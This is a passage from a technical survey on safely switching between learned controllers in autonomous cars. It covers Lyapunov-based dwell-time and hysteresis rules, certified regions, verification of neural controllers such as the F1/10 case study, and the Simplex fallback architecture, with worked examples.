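These matrices do not quite fit a car. For the same $x_2$, $A_2$ changes $x_1$ ten times as fast as $A_1$ does, whereas a car's lateral error changes at its sideways speed whichever controller is steering. A version for a lane uses two controllers that differ only in how hard they steer back. If $y$ is the distance from the lane centre, let

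$$\ddot y = -k y - 0.2\, \dot y,$$

with $k = 10$ for a firm controller and $k = 1$ for a gentle one. Each brings the car back to the centre when it drives alone. Now suppose the firm controller steers whenever the car is heading back to the centre and the gentle one whenever it is moving away. The firm controller builds up sideways speed, and the gentle one is slow to stop it. Each swing is then about 2.6 times as wide as the last, so an error of 10 cm grows to 26 cm, 67 cm and 1.7 metres in about six seconds.

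A selector could produce this pattern by accident if its estimate of the context depended on which way the car was pointing. For example, the camera might see a wet strip only when the car turned towards the verge.

### One function for all controllers

Engineers usually prove stability with a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number $V(x)$ that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls along every path the system can take. One example is the energy of a ball rolling in a bowl with friction. The ball may roll up the far side, but its energy keeps falling, so it must end at the bottom. Engineers can complete the proof by checking the rate of change of $V$ at each state, without computing the path.

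A Lyapunov function also yields the invariant sets that a safety proof needs. Since $V$ never rises, a car that starts where $V(x) \le c$ stays there. A stable controller can still be unsafe, because even without switching, $A_1$ triples the state from $(1, 0)$ before shrinking it.

If the same function falls under every controller in the ensemble, it is a common Lyapunov function, and the selector can safely switch at any time and in any order. This is the strongest guarantee for switching because it holds for any selector, even one that chooses at random. But $A_1$ and $A_2$ can't have a common Lyapunov function, because it would have to fall along the path that triples at every quarter turn. There is also no particular reason to expect networks trained separately for dry and wet roads to share one.

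### Separate functions and a minimum stay

Branicky (1993), in *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems*, introduced multiple Lyapunov functions, which give each controller $i$ its own function $V_i$. While controller $i$ is in command, $V_i$ falls at a rate of at least $\lambda$. When another controller takes over, the relevant function changes too, and its value may jump up. The proof needs a limit $\mu$ on that jump:

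$$\dot V_i \le -\lambda V_i, \qquad V_i(x) \le \mu V_j(x) \quad \text{for all states } x \text{ and controllers } i, j.$$

If controller $j$ stays in command for a time $\tau$ and then hands over to $i$, the value just after the switch is at most $\mu e^{-\lambda \tau}$ times the value at the start of the stay. It is no higher than before if

$$\tau \ge \frac{\ln \mu}{\lambda}.$$

This minimum stay is the dwell time. With $\mu = 4$ and $\lambda = 1$ per second, it is 1.39 s, or about 14 control periods of 0.1 s, during which the car in the example covers 28 metres. If the minimum stay is any longer, $V$ shrinks to zero over repeated switches. When $\mu = 1$, the controllers share a common Lyapunov function, and the formula correctly gives a dwell time of zero.

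Hespanha and Morse work from the same conditions in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (December 1999). They write the decay rate as $2\lambda_0$, which would make the formula $\ln \mu / 2\lambda_0$, but their theorem states only that some finite dwell time is enough.

For $A_1$ and $A_2$, suitable functions are $V_1 = 10x_1^2 + x_2^2$ and $V_2 = x_1^2 + 10x_2^2$. Both fall at a rate of 0.2 per second, and $\mu$ is 10, so the formula gives a dwell time of 11.5 s. That is long for a system that completes a turn every two seconds, but the formula is nearly exact here. Switching every 11.42 s, after 23 quarter turns, still lets the state grow by 0.9% each time.

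Suppose that no state with $V_i \le 1$ involves a crash or a lane departure, for any controller $i$. By the same inequalities, if the selector switches only when the current controller's function is at most $1/\mu$, the next controller's function starts at 1 or lower and then falls, so the car never leaves the safe set. With $\mu = 4$ and quadratic functions, the set in which switching is allowed is the safe set shrunk to half its width. If $V_i \le 1$ keeps the car within 80 cm of the lane centre, then $V_i \le 1/4$ keeps it within 40 cm.

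This rule is less restrictive than a timer. The dwell time is the longest the selector could have to wait for $V_i$ to fall from 1 to $1/\mu$, but a car already near the centre can switch immediately.

Gusts and bumps lengthen the wait. If they can raise $V$ at a rate of up to $w$, so that $\dot V_i \le -\lambda V_i + w$, the time needed to fall from 1 to $1/\mu$ becomes

$$\tau = \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln \frac{1 - w/\lambda}{1/\mu - w/\lambda}.$$

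With $w = 0.1$ per second, the dwell time in the example rises from 1.39 s to 1.79 s. At $w = 0.25$ the denominator reaches zero, and $V_i$ may never fall far enough for a switch.

A finite $\mu$ also requires all the controllers to have the same target. If the dry controller aims for 20 m/s and the wet one for 15 m/s, the dry controller's function is zero at 20 m/s while the wet controller's is not, so no finite $\mu$ exists. Hespanha and Morse acknowledge that this condition may exclude some nonlinear systems.

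When the targets differ, the car can still be shown to end up in a region around them, though not at a single point. *Practical Stabilization of Switched Affine Systems under Dwell Time* (2026) studies this problem for linear systems with added constants. Its more flexible Lyapunov functions allow a longer minimum dwell time for a given target region, or a smaller region for a given dwell time. For a car, a long minimum dwell time would therefore tend to mean a looser limit on its speed and position.

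Dwell time would not have kept the car safe in Aslam and colleagues' AirSim experiment, because the dwell-time formula assumes that the next controller can recover from any state in which it takes over, and the turning network could not recover from every such state. The usual remedy is to switch only when the car is in the next controller's certified region, the set of states from which that controller has been proved to keep the car safe.

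### Average dwell time and hysteresis

A fixed dwell time forbids two quick switches even after a long quiet period. Hespanha and Morse relaxed it by limiting the number of switches $N(t, s)$ between times $s$ and $t$:

$$N(t, s) \le N_0 + \frac{t - s}{\tau_D}.$$

Here $\tau_D$ is the average dwell time, and the chatter bound $N_0$ allows bursts of switching. With $\tau_D = 1.5$ s and $N_0 = 3$, the selector can switch up to 23 times in 30 seconds, and a few switches can come almost at once. A fixed dwell time corresponds to $N_0 = 1$.

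Each switch multiplies $V$ by at most $\mu$, so after a time $T$

$$V(T) \le \mu^{N_0}\, e^{(\ln \mu / \tau_D - \lambda) T}\, V(0).$$

The exponential shrinks if $\tau_D > \ln \mu / \lambda$, whatever the value of $N_0$, so Hespanha and Morse can prove stability for any chatter bound. Safety is more demanding because the factor $\mu^{N_0}$ grows with the chatter bound, and if that bound is large, a car can leave the lane even though the system is stable. With $\mu = 4$ and $N_0 = 3$, the factor is 64, so a car that must stay within $V \le 1$ has to start within $V \le 1/64$. If $V$ is quadratic, that starting region is an eighth as wide as the safe set.

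Engineers also can't reuse a dwell time found by experiment as an average dwell time. The formula $\ln \mu / \lambda$ applies to both fixed and average dwell times, but a particular system may tolerate a shorter fixed dwell time than the formula requires. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2024) gives a counterexample in which a value guarantees stability as a fixed dwell time but not as an average.

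Hysteresis slows switching without a timer. The selector changes controllers only when a rival is better by a clear margin. In Hespanha and Morse's version, the engineer doesn't know exactly how the machine behaves, so the system holds $m$ candidate models, each with its own controller. It computes a score $\pi_p$ for each model by adding up squared prediction errors, with older errors fading at a rate $2\beta$. If $\sigma$ is the model in use, the selector switches to $q$ only when

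$$(1 + h)\, \pi_q \le \pi_\sigma, \qquad h > 0.$$

They prove that this rule produces an average dwell time of

$$\tau_D = \frac{\ln(1 + h)}{2 \beta m},$$

and that all signals stay bounded under bounded noise and disturbances if $\beta$ is small enough relative to $\ln(1+h)$. Earlier proofs relied on showing that switching eventually stopped, which noise usually prevents.

In this formula, the average dwell time falls sharply as the number of controllers grows. With two controllers, $\beta = 0.1$ per second and $h = 1$, it is 1.73 s. With 15, the number in the main experiments of Luque-Cerpa and colleagues, it is 0.23 s. To raise it to 1.39 s by changing $h$ alone, a rival's score would have to be 64 times lower before the selector could switch.

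A selector that compares violation probabilities can also use hysteresis, but the proof does not apply to it. Hespanha and Morse's scores add up errors over time, so they change gradually, while a risk estimate can jump as soon as the context estimate does. With $h = 0.3$ and the crash rates assumed earlier for the dry and wet controllers, a context estimate that alternates between dry and wet still causes a switch every time it changes.

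With $h = 0.5$ the selector stops switching back and forth, because on a wet road 1.5 times the wet controller's 30% violation probability is 45%, which is more than the dry controller's 40%. But a car that starts with the dry controller then keeps it on the wet road, at a regret of 10 percentage points. In general, hysteresis that makes handovers safer can also make the choice of controller worse, adding regret of up to $h$ times the best controller's violation probability.

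### Finding the functions for neural controllers

Everything above depends on knowing $V_i$, $\lambda$ and $\mu$, which engineers can compute for linear systems. *Linear Programming based Lower Bounds on Average Dwell-Time via Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2023), for example, uses a standard optimisation method to calculate average dwell times for linear subsystems.

A network that drives from camera images is much harder to verify. To check that $V$ falls, an engineer must know which command the network will give in each physical state, but the same position and speed can produce very different images depending on glare, shadows and the colour of the car ahead. The proof would have to cover every image the camera could record in that state, and nobody has an equation for that set. Engineers can sample images in a simulator and check that $V$ falls on each of them, but this gives statistical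 evidence rather than a proof, because $V$ might not fall on the images they didn't sample.

*Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (Huang, Li and Yin, 2026) instead trains a neural network to represent the Lyapunov functions, for systems that can switch only in certain regions of the state space. Training penalises a function wherever it is not positive, wherever it fails to fall, and wherever the next system's function is not lower than the current one's at an allowed switch. $V$ therefore has to drop at every switch, which is stricter than the condition with $\mu = 4$, but no minimum stay is needed.

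A solver then searches the whole region for a state that breaks one of these conditions. The method adds any such state to the training data and repeats the process until the solver finds no more. The final search proves that the trained candidate meets the conditions, within the solver's tolerance and outside a small excluded ball around the target.

One of the test cases uses two linear systems closely related to $A_1$ and $A_2$. Each is stable, but the state grows by about 13% per quarter turn under the worst switching. Huang, Li and Yin found functions that met all the conditions when the systems could switch only inside two small boxes.

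Training breaks down when switching is allowed everywhere, a failure called mode collapse. This happens because, if the system can switch both ways in the same state, each Lyapunov function must be lower than the other there, which is impossible. Relaxing "lower than" to "no higher than" forces the functions to be equal, so they amount to a single common Lyapunov function.

The method is still far from usable on a driving network, because it needs the equations of every system and all the examples have only two state variables. The guarantee is stated for every starting state in the region, but its conditions don't keep the state inside. In the two-system test, the region is a disc of radius 6, and a state that starts at distance 6 along the $x_2$ axis under the first system reaches a distance of about 6.8. For a car, leaving the region might mean leaving the lane, so the guarantee should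 cover only a set $V \le c$ that fits inside the region.

A more realistic target may be a car in which the driving network only proposes a path and a smaller controller follows it. This controller takes positions and speeds as input, so its Lyapunov function does not have to account for images. A proof using that function would show that the car follows the path, but not that the path is safe.

### When the car cannot wait

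Enforcing a dwell time can delay an urgent switch until it is too late to avoid a collision. Suppose the dry controller has just taken over, and the road turns wet 80 metres before the obstacle. The selector detects the change immediately. If the car brakes now at 3 m/s², it stops after 67 metres, 13 metres short of the obstacle. But with a dwell time of 14 control periods, the dry controller stays in command for another 28 metres. It does not brake, because on a dry road it could still stop in 33 metres. The car then has only 52 metres left to brake, and it hits the obstacle at about 34 km/h.

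The dwell-time proof does not cover this case, because it assumes that every controller makes its own function fall. The dry controller may not do so on a wet road, and the situation worsens the longer it has to stay. Hespanha and Morse warn that with nonlinear systems a forced stay can lead to finite escape, in which the state grows without limit in a finite time. For example, under $\dot x = x^2$ the state goes from 1 to infinity in one second, before a dwell time of 1.39 s is over. For this reason, designers of adaptive controllers for nonlinear systems have mostly preferred hysteresis. Late detection of the wet road would add to the delay. Vu and Morgansen's *Stability of Feedback Switched Systems with State and Switching Delays* gives a stability condition for linear systems that limits the delays as well as the average dwell time.

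The usual reply is to exempt the fallback controller, so that the selector must wait before switching between learned controllers but can brake at any time. In the example, the fallback would start braking at 80 metres and the car would stop in time. This seems right, but it has two drawbacks.

An exempt switch can come just after another switch, when $V$ may still be close to 1. The fallback's own function could then start as high as $\mu$, outside the set that the proof covers. Without the timer, the system therefore needs a separate check that the fallback can still keep the car safe from its current state.

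The return to the learned controller must also obey a minimum stay or a similar rule. If the selector could both enter and leave the fallback at any time, it could alternate between the two controllers at every control step, and the state could grow as it does with $A_1$ and $A_2$. An average dwell time can allow for an occasional emergency switch through $N_0$, but each one multiplies the bound by another factor of $\mu$.

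### The timing rules in ROSE-Drive

ROSE-Drive, which selects controllers separately for steering and speed, has detailed timing rules for the layer that follows a planned path. By default, this layer uses a PID controller, a standard formula that corrects an error according to its size, its accumulated total and its rate of change. If the car follows the path badly, a small neural network takes over. The system runs in steps of 0.05 s and measures the path-following error as the largest of three ratios: lateral error divided by 0.5 metres, heading error divided by 15°, and speed error divided by 2.5 m/s.

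| Event | Rule |
|---|---|
| Switch to the learned path follower | Error above 1 for 0.3 s |
| Return to PID | Error below 0.5 for 0.5 s |
| Longest use of the learned path follower | 3 s |
| Cooldown to limit repeated switching | 1 s |
| Extra trigger for the learned path follower | Four alternations between accelerating and braking within 2 s |
| Expiry of a stored path | Ten steps, or 0.5 s |
| Trial of the driving model after a skill finishes | Up to 2 s |

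The error limits of 1 and 0.5 are a form of hysteresis, and the waiting times filter out brief spikes. The system measures the error against a path that is 0.25 to 0.6 s old because a new path often starts at the car's current position, which would hide any drift from the previous one.

Huang and colleagues prove nothing about these rules, and they give no Lyapunov function, no value of $\mu$ and no argument that 1 s of cooldown is enough. The dwell-time formula shows what such an argument would need. If the cooldown starts when PID takes back control, a full cycle takes at least 1.5 s and contains two switches, so the average dwell time is at least about 0.75 s. With $\mu = 4$, a dwell time of 0.75 s would be enough only if $V$ decayed exponentially at a rate above 1.85 per second under both path followers. A conflicting task or an invalid path also resets the error monitor, which could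 make switches more frequent than in this estimate.

The system does exempt emergency braking. Its safety filter can brake or limit the speed without waiting for a timer, no matter which component is in command.

The only evidence for the rules comes from simulation, and it mostly concerns the trial of the driving model. On 62 Bench2Drive routes, the full system succeeded on 60 and had no collisions with other vehicles. When Huang and colleagues removed both the trial and the readiness checks before it, the system succeeded on 55 and had four such collisions. That suggests careful handovers help, but each version ran only once per route, and the team had used 82 of the benchmark's 220 routes during development. None of the comparisons varied the error limits, the 3 s maximum or the cooldown, so it is unclear whether those values matter or others would work better.

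## Handing over only inside the next controller's certified region

Engineers work out a certified region $R_j$ for each controller $j$, and the selector may hand over to $j$ only if the car's current state lies in $R_j$. This rule restricts the states in which the selector may switch, whereas a dwell time restricts how often it switches.

### Why the rule keeps the car safe

Let $S$ be the set of states that the specification allows, and let $F_i(x, w)$ be the state one control step after $x$ when controller $i$ drives and the disturbance (a gust, say, or a bump) is $w$. The proof assumes that for every controller $i$

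$$R_i \subseteq S, \qquad x \in R_i \;\Rightarrow\; F_i(x, w) \in R_i \ \text{ for every allowed } w.$$

In words, each region contains only safe states and is invariant under its own controller.

If the car starts inside the first controller's region, it is always in the region of whichever controller is in command. The proof is by induction. Suppose that at step $t$ controller $i$ is driving and the car is in $R_i$. By invariance, the car is still in $R_i$ at step $t+1$, so the claim holds if the selector keeps $i$. If the selector switches to $j$, the claim also holds, because the rule allows the switch only when the car is in $R_j$. Since every region lies inside $S$, the car is always safe.

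The proof holds however often the selector switches, and even if it picks at random among the permitted controllers. Safety during handover therefore does not depend on how well the selector chooses, which is what regret measures. The rule does not ensure progress, though, because a car could switch at every step and never reach its destination.

For the matrices $A_1$ and $A_2$ from the discussion of dwell time, the certified regions can be $10x_1^2 + x_2^2 \le 10$ for $A_1$ and $x_1^2 + 10x_2^2 \le 10$ for $A_2$. The earlier example switched to $A_2$ at $(0, -3.01)$, where $x_1^2 + 10x_2^2$ is about 91, so the rule would have forbidden the switch. Under the rule, the state never gets further than 3.16 from zero, however the selector behaves.

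The induction covers only the moments when the controller acts. A car at 20 m/s travels 2 metres between those moments, so engineers must also check the path in between. The specification must also be a condition on the state, so a rule such as "never out of the lane for more than 30 steps" fits only if the state includes a counter of steps spent outside the lane.

### Making the regions overlap

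If the regions of two controllers do not overlap, the selector can never switch between them. The current controller must then stay in command, which is safe as long as its own region is invariant. A lane follower that reaches the end of its lane has no invariant region, so the car needs another controller to bring it into the next controller's region. One variant in the AirSim experiment did this by slowing down before each turn, but without any proof that this would work.

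Burridge, Rizzi and Koditschek developed sequential composition, a systematic way to arrange the overlap, in *Dynamically Dexterous Robot Behaviors*. Their robot had to bat a ball past an obstacle with a flat paddle and bring it to rest at a chosen spot on the paddle. Each controller has a goal and a domain, the set of states from which it reaches that goal. The designer starts with the controller that finishes the task and adds others whose goals lie inside the domain of a controller already in the chain. At any moment, the robot considers the controllers whose domains contain the current state and uses the one closest to the end of the chain.

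The robot also makes progress, because control only moves towards the end of the chain. The combined controller works from any state in any of the individual controllers' domains. According to *Sequential Composition of Dynamically Dexterous Robot Behaviors*, a ball that starts in the "safe workspace" stays there and eventually reaches the goal. However, this guarantee depends on the paper's empirical estimates of the domains.

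Anirudha Majumdar and Russ Tedrake applied this idea to moving robots. A funnel is a tube around a planned trajectory that the robot provably stays inside despite bounded disturbances. They computed a library of funnels in advance for a small aeroplane. In flight, the aeroplane picks a funnel whose entrance contains its current state and whose tube misses the obstacles. It can chain two funnels if the exit of the first fits inside the entrance of the second. Each controller therefore needs to guarantee safety only until its funnel's exit, rather than indefinitely.

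The car with the obstacle needs this kind of preparation. Suppose engineers have proved that the dry controller stops in time on a dry road if $d > v^2/12$, and the wet controller on a wet road if $d > v^2/6$. If the road turns wet 50 metres before the obstacle, the car must enter the wet stretch below $\sqrt{6 \times 50} \approx 17.3$ m/s to be in the wet controller's region. Braking at 6 m/s², the dry controller needs about 8 metres of dry road to slow the car to that speed, so it needs information about the wet stretch before the car gets there.

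### Certifying a region for a neural network

The formulas $v^2/12$ and $v^2/6$ describe a car that brakes in time. Showing that a particular network brakes the car in time is harder, and is usually done by reachability analysis, which computes a set containing every state the car could reach.

The calculation starts from a box of states, for instance $d$ between 70 and 71 metres and $v$ between 19.8 and 20.2 m/s. The next step is to bound the network's output over the whole box. If the inputs $x$ to a layer lie between $l$ and $u$, then

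$$W^+ l + W^- u + b \;\le\; Wx + b \;\le\; W^+ u + W^- l + b,$$

where $W^+$ keeps only the positive weights and $W^-$ only the negative ones. Common activation functions never decrease, so applying them to both ends gives valid bounds for the next layer.

Suppose the program calculates that the network brakes at between 0 and 1 m/s². The vehicle model then gives a new box, with $v$ between 19.7 and 20.2 m/s and $d$ between about 67.98 and 69.03 metres. The program repeats the calculation from the new box and stops if any box contains an unsafe state. If all boxes are safe for $N$ steps, the car is safe for that long. If the last box also fits inside the first, the union of all the boxes is an invariant set and can serve as the certified region.

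Another approach is to guess a region and check that no single step from inside it leads out. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Zhou, 2023) breaks that check into smaller ones. In the paper's case studies, verification then took seconds instead of taking hours or producing no result.

Boxes tend to grow much faster than the true set of states. Suppose a controller brakes with a deceleration $a$, in m/s², equal to the speed $v$ in m/s. Over one step of 0.1 s, the speed becomes $0.9v$, and differences in speed shrink by 10%. Interval arithmetic does not track the dependence of $a$ on $v$, so it combines the highest speed with the weakest braking, and the computed range grows by 10% instead. After 5 seconds, the true range has shrunk from 0.4 m/s to 2 mm/s, but the computed range is 47 m/s wide. Better tools use Taylor models, which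 track such dependencies through polynomials, and split the starting set into small pieces, but both methods take more computing time.

The analysis also needs a formula for what the sensors measure in each state. For LiDAR, which measures distances with lasers, the formula follows from geometry if the walls are known. Camera images usually have no such formula. The model must also include other road users and limits on what they can do. If those limits are loose, the reachable set soon fills the road. The proof doesn't cover pedestrians if the model leaves them out.

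### A verified racing car that still crashed

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) tried this on an F1/10 car, a one-tenth-scale racing car that drove at up to about 2.4 m/s through hallways with right-angle turns. A network with two hidden layers turned LiDAR distances into steering commands. They aimed to prove that a car starting anywhere in a 20 cm range would stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for 7 seconds, long enough to take one turn.

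A full LiDAR scan has 1,081 rays. The tool Verisig verified 7 of 12 networks that used 21 rays and none that used 61. Near a corner, one ray may hit different walls depending on exactly where the car is, and Verisig must follow each possibility separately. To keep the sets of possible states small, the team cut the range of starting positions into pieces 0.2 to 0.5 cm wide. Verisig nearly verified one of the two networks with 41 rays, but 2 of its 100 pieces did not finish within 24 hours, and the pieces took more than three hours each on average. The neural network accounted for only about a tenth of the verification time, and most of the rest went into the models of the car and the LiDAR.

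The team then ran all 12 of the 21-ray networks on a real car, ten times each. With most reflective surfaces covered, the car avoided the walls in 109 of 120 runs. The networks with a finished proof did about as well as the others (91% of runs were safe, against 90%), although Ivanov and colleagues describe verification as strongly correlated with safe behaviour. With the reflective surfaces uncovered, only 76 of 120 runs were safe, and one verified network crashed in all ten of its runs.

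The proof was correct, but its LiDAR model did not allow for reflected rays, which make it look as if there were no wall in that direction. The crashes reappeared in simulation once the team removed five rays near the turn. The size of the pieces may have been a better warning than the proof. With the surfaces uncovered, the two verified networks that needed the smallest pieces were safe in only 2 of 20 runs, while the other five were safe in 45 of 50.

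*Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) studies a similar car with random noise on each of its 21 rays. The noise is more realistic than perfect sensing, but uniform noise is a different fault from a ray that misses a wall.

Tools have improved since the 2019 numbers. Still, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) write in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* that verification generally scales only to networks of modest size and that realistic sensors remain hard to model.

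### One controller for each part of the track

A proof for 7 seconds and one turn does not cover a whole track. In *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues split the drive into segments, such as straights and turns, train a controller for each kind, and verify each controller on its own segment. They also show that the car leaves every segment in a state from which the next controller is safe. The method applies the funnel argument to a track and covers segments in any order without a new proof for each track.

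Related methods exist outside driving. *Verified Compositions of Neural Network Controllers* (2022) combines trained controllers to navigate aerial vehicles, and *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (Mandal, 2024) chains certificates for a simulated spacecraft.

Watson and colleagues replace the yes-or-no regions with probabilities. They divide the positions and headings of a simulated F1Tenth (formerly F1/10) car into a grid. For each grid state and kind of segment, they record how often a perception network misjudges the state. They use these error rates to build a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one, and compute the probability that the car hits a wall or runs out of time.

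The handover condition is now a statement about probability distributions. Suppose a segment that starts in a distribution satisfying $\phi$ fails with probability at most $\epsilon$, and otherwise ends in one satisfying $\psi$. If $\psi$ implies the starting condition of the next segment, whose failure probability is at most $\epsilon'$, then both together fail with probability at most

$$1 - (1 - \epsilon)(1 - \epsilon').$$

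If the same condition holds before and after every kind of segment, and each segment fails with probability at most $\epsilon$, then a sequence of $k$ segments, in any order, fails with probability at most $1 - (1-\epsilon)^k$.

The results below are worst cases over starting distributions in which the car is centred and facing straight ahead with at least 90% probability.

| Four segments in order | Highest failure probability |
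|---|---|
| Straight, straight, straight, straight | 0% |
| Right, straight, straight, right | 6.0% |
| Right, right, right, right | 6.9% |
| Left, left, left, left | 33.8% |
| Right, straight, straight, left | 51.4% |

The last route has only one left turn but fails more often than the route with four, probably because the right turn leaves the car badly placed for the left turn. When the car mostly starts on the right-hand side, the failure probability for four left turns rises to 80.4%. Testing the left-turn controller from a centred start would have missed much of this risk.

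For segments in arbitrary order, the bound is too loose to help. The smallest bound $\epsilon$ on the chance of failure per segment that the search found was 74%. Excluding left turns lowered it to 13%, which still allows a 75% chance of failure over ten segments. Watson and colleagues advise treating the absolute numbers with caution because the model is so coarse.

They also assume that perception errors are independent from one step to the next, given the state and the conditions. Real errors often persist, since glare that hides a lane marking in one image will probably hide it in the next. Persistent errors could push a car much further off course than the model predicts.

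### Adding controllers for pedestrians and traffic

*Runtime Interchange for Adaptive Re-use of Intelligent Cyber-Physical System Controllers* (Pearce, Yang and colleagues, 2021) tested the steering network from the F1/10 study in a simulated car among pedestrians and other cars. The car never crashed on an empty track, but it crashed in 30.8% of 1,000 trials with one pedestrian, and the average crash rate with three cars and two pedestrians was 85.5%. The network had learned only to avoid walls, and it did not control the throttle.

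Their remedy, Runtime Interchange, keeps the network unchanged and adds other controllers around it. In normal mode, the network steers at full throttle. In cautious mode, it still steers, but a distance controller sets the speed. In stopping mode, the car swerves and brakes. Each mode has a policy that defines when the selector may use it. Normal mode, for example, ends as soon as the LiDAR detects something less than 1.2 distance units ahead, and becomes available again only after six consecutive readings above that limit.

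The crash rate fell to zero in every setting except the busiest, where it was 0.6%. Pedestrians walking into cars caused most of those crashes. The selector changed mode in at most 1.6% of control cycles and added about 2% to the computing time.

Pearce and colleagues prove that the selected output always satisfies the policy of some mode. This does not prove that the car avoids collisions, because the designers wrote the policies by hand and the method does not show that 1.2 units is enough distance to stop. To turn such a policy into a certified region, engineers would have to derive the distance from the car's speed and braking ability.

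### A proof with no time limit

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, make that derivation for a car on a single motorway lane. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems that mix computer decisions with physical motion. For a car at position $x_e$ and speed $v_e$ behind another at $x_o$ and $v_o$, the certified region is, in essence,

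$$x_e + \frac{v_e^2}{2b} + L < x_o + \frac{v_o^2}{2B},$$

where $L$ is the length of a car, $b$ the weakest braking that the rear car can count on, and $B$ the strongest braking of the car in front. If both brake as hard as these limits allow, they stop without touching. With a stationary obstacle and $d$ measured from the front bumper, this becomes $d > v^2/2b$, the region in the running example.

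The prover uses the region to derive a test for every action. For instance, holding a steady speed for another control period $T$ needs an extra $v_e T$ metres. On the wet road at 20 m/s, with $T = 0.1$ s, that brings the total to 69 metres. The proof allows the reaction time and braking force to vary within bounds, and it covers trips of any length.

A given network must still be checked to see whether it passes the test everywhere in the region. The team trained a network to choose between braking, holding speed and accelerating. Their verifier took 3.6 hours and found 14,917 sets of inputs for which the network chose an unsafe action. Simulations based on these inputs produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, all avoidable by braking, and 3,593 crashes when the car in front braked hard.

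A second network trained with more emergency braking had no crashes in 1,000 test runs with a braking car in front. The verifier still found 11,059 unsafe sets, and simulations started from those sets produced thousands of crashes. The test result depended on which starting states the simulator happened to draw, whereas a proof covers the whole region.

Neither network could be certified, but the region was still useful. When the car in front braked hard, the first network crashed in 99.6% of runs that started inside the region. When the system replaced every action that failed the test, it never crashed.

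Even this proof depends on the model matching the world, or in this case the simulator. In the simulator's default settings, the "brake" command could make a slow car speed up, because it only lowered the target speed, which might still be above the car's current speed. In some simulated runs, the car crashed despite emergency braking, which the proof rules out. The simulator was computing motion in steps that were too coarse, and using finer steps removed the crashes.

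### Looking up the right region

A certified region belongs to a controller in a particular context $\xi$, so the rule should use $R_j(\xi)$. Each of these studies makes an assumption about how the selector obtains $\xi$. Watson and colleagues give their controller an oracle that always identifies the current track segment. Pearce and colleagues require designers to know every operating mode in advance and leave open what to do when a new one appears. In the proof by Prebet and colleagues, the context is implicit in the constant $b$, which engineers must set before the car drives.

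When the car is travelling at 20 m/s and is 50 metres from the obstacle, its state is well inside the dry controller's region if the selector looks up the dry road, but outside every region if it looks up the wet road. Distance and speed are the same in both cases, so the state test cannot detect that the selector has looked up the wrong road.

In their compositional study, Ivanov and colleagues go furthest in removing the assumption that the car knows which track segment it is in. They also train a network to recognise the segment from LiDAR, and they verify that network. The proof then depends on the LiDAR model and on the track containing only the kinds of segment they modelled.

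## A fallback controller and a test before every step

Certifying a region for each learned controller is slow, and for networks that drive from camera images it is mostly not yet possible. The Simplex architecture needs a certified region only for the fallback controller. Before every control step, the selector tests whether the fallback could still keep the car safe after one more step under the learned controller. If not, the fallback takes over immediately.

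Lui Sha and colleagues presented Simplex in 1998 as a way to upgrade control software safely while a machine was running. In a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Sha argued more generally that a complicated program nobody can fully check may run the machine as long as a simple, verified program can still rescue it. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) compares this arrangement to a driving instructor's car, which has a second steering wheel and a second set of brakes.

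Early versions could switch only from the complicated program to the fallback. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the complicated program then stayed off until a person turned it back on.

### The proof

Let $R$ be the fallback's certified region and $U$ the set of commands that a learned controller may issue. Let $F(x, u, w)$ be the state one step after $x$ under command $u$ and disturbance $w$. The car passes the test in state $x$ if

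$$F(x, u, w) \in R \quad \text{for every } u \in U \text{ and every allowed } w.$$

As before, $R$ contains only safe states, and the fallback never drives the car out of it.

Safety follows by induction. Suppose the car is in $R$ at step $t$. If it passes the test, a learned controller issues the next command, and the car is still in $R$ at step $t+1$ because the test checked every command in $U$. If it fails the test, the fallback issues the command, and the car stays in $R$ because $R$ is invariant under the fallback. A car that starts in $R$ therefore never leaves it.

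This proof does not depend on which learned controller is in command. It holds for two controllers or 15, whether the selector picks the best one, the worst one or one at random. It also holds for a weighted average of their commands, provided the average is in $U$. Switching between the dry and wet controllers therefore requires no dwell time and no certified region for either. A poor choice of controller still makes the fallback intervene more often and slows the trip.

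Looking one step ahead is enough because $R$ already accounts for everything that happens later. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues' selector has no such region, so it may switch to the fallback too late to keep the car safe.

The proof holds only if the model of one step is correct, the learned commands really are limited, and the test runs at every step. Phan and colleagues also assume that the controllers have access to the full state of the system. Engineers can allow for a bounded sensor error by testing every state consistent with the measurement. The selector must also look up the $R$ that matches the road surface, wet or dry.

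### The dry road at 20 m/s

In the running example, the fallback brakes at 6 m/s² on a dry road, so $R$ is the set of states with $d > v^2/12$. Suppose the learned controllers can accelerate by at most 2 m/s². Full acceleration is the worst command, because it leaves the car both nearest to the obstacle and at the highest speed. In one step from 20 m/s, the car covers

$$0.1 \times 20 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 0.1^2 = 2.01 \text{ m}$$

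and reaches 20.2 m/s. The fallback then needs $20.2^2/12 \approx 34.0$ metres to stop. A learned controller may therefore stay in command only if the gap exceeds about 36.0 metres. The car can't hit the obstacle in the middle of the step, because the gap only shrinks while the car moves forward and is still positive at the end.

Braking from 20 m/s takes 33.3 metres, so the test makes the fallback intervene 2.7 metres earlier than necessary. A slower control loop would increase this margin. If the selector ran the test only every 0.5 s, the gap would have to exceed 47.0 metres.

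The selector can recover some of this distance by testing only the command that the learned controller actually proposes, as Phan and colleagues do. At 20 m/s on the dry road, the required gap then depends on the command:

| Proposed command | Gap must exceed |
|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 36.0 m |
| Hold speed | 35.3 m |
| Brake at 3 m/s² | 34.3 m |
| Brake at 6 m/s² | 33.3 m |

A learned controller that brakes as hard as the fallback can stay active up to the edge of $R$. However, the selector has to wait for the network's output before it can run the test. A safety filter goes further and adjusts an unsafe command just enough to pass the test.

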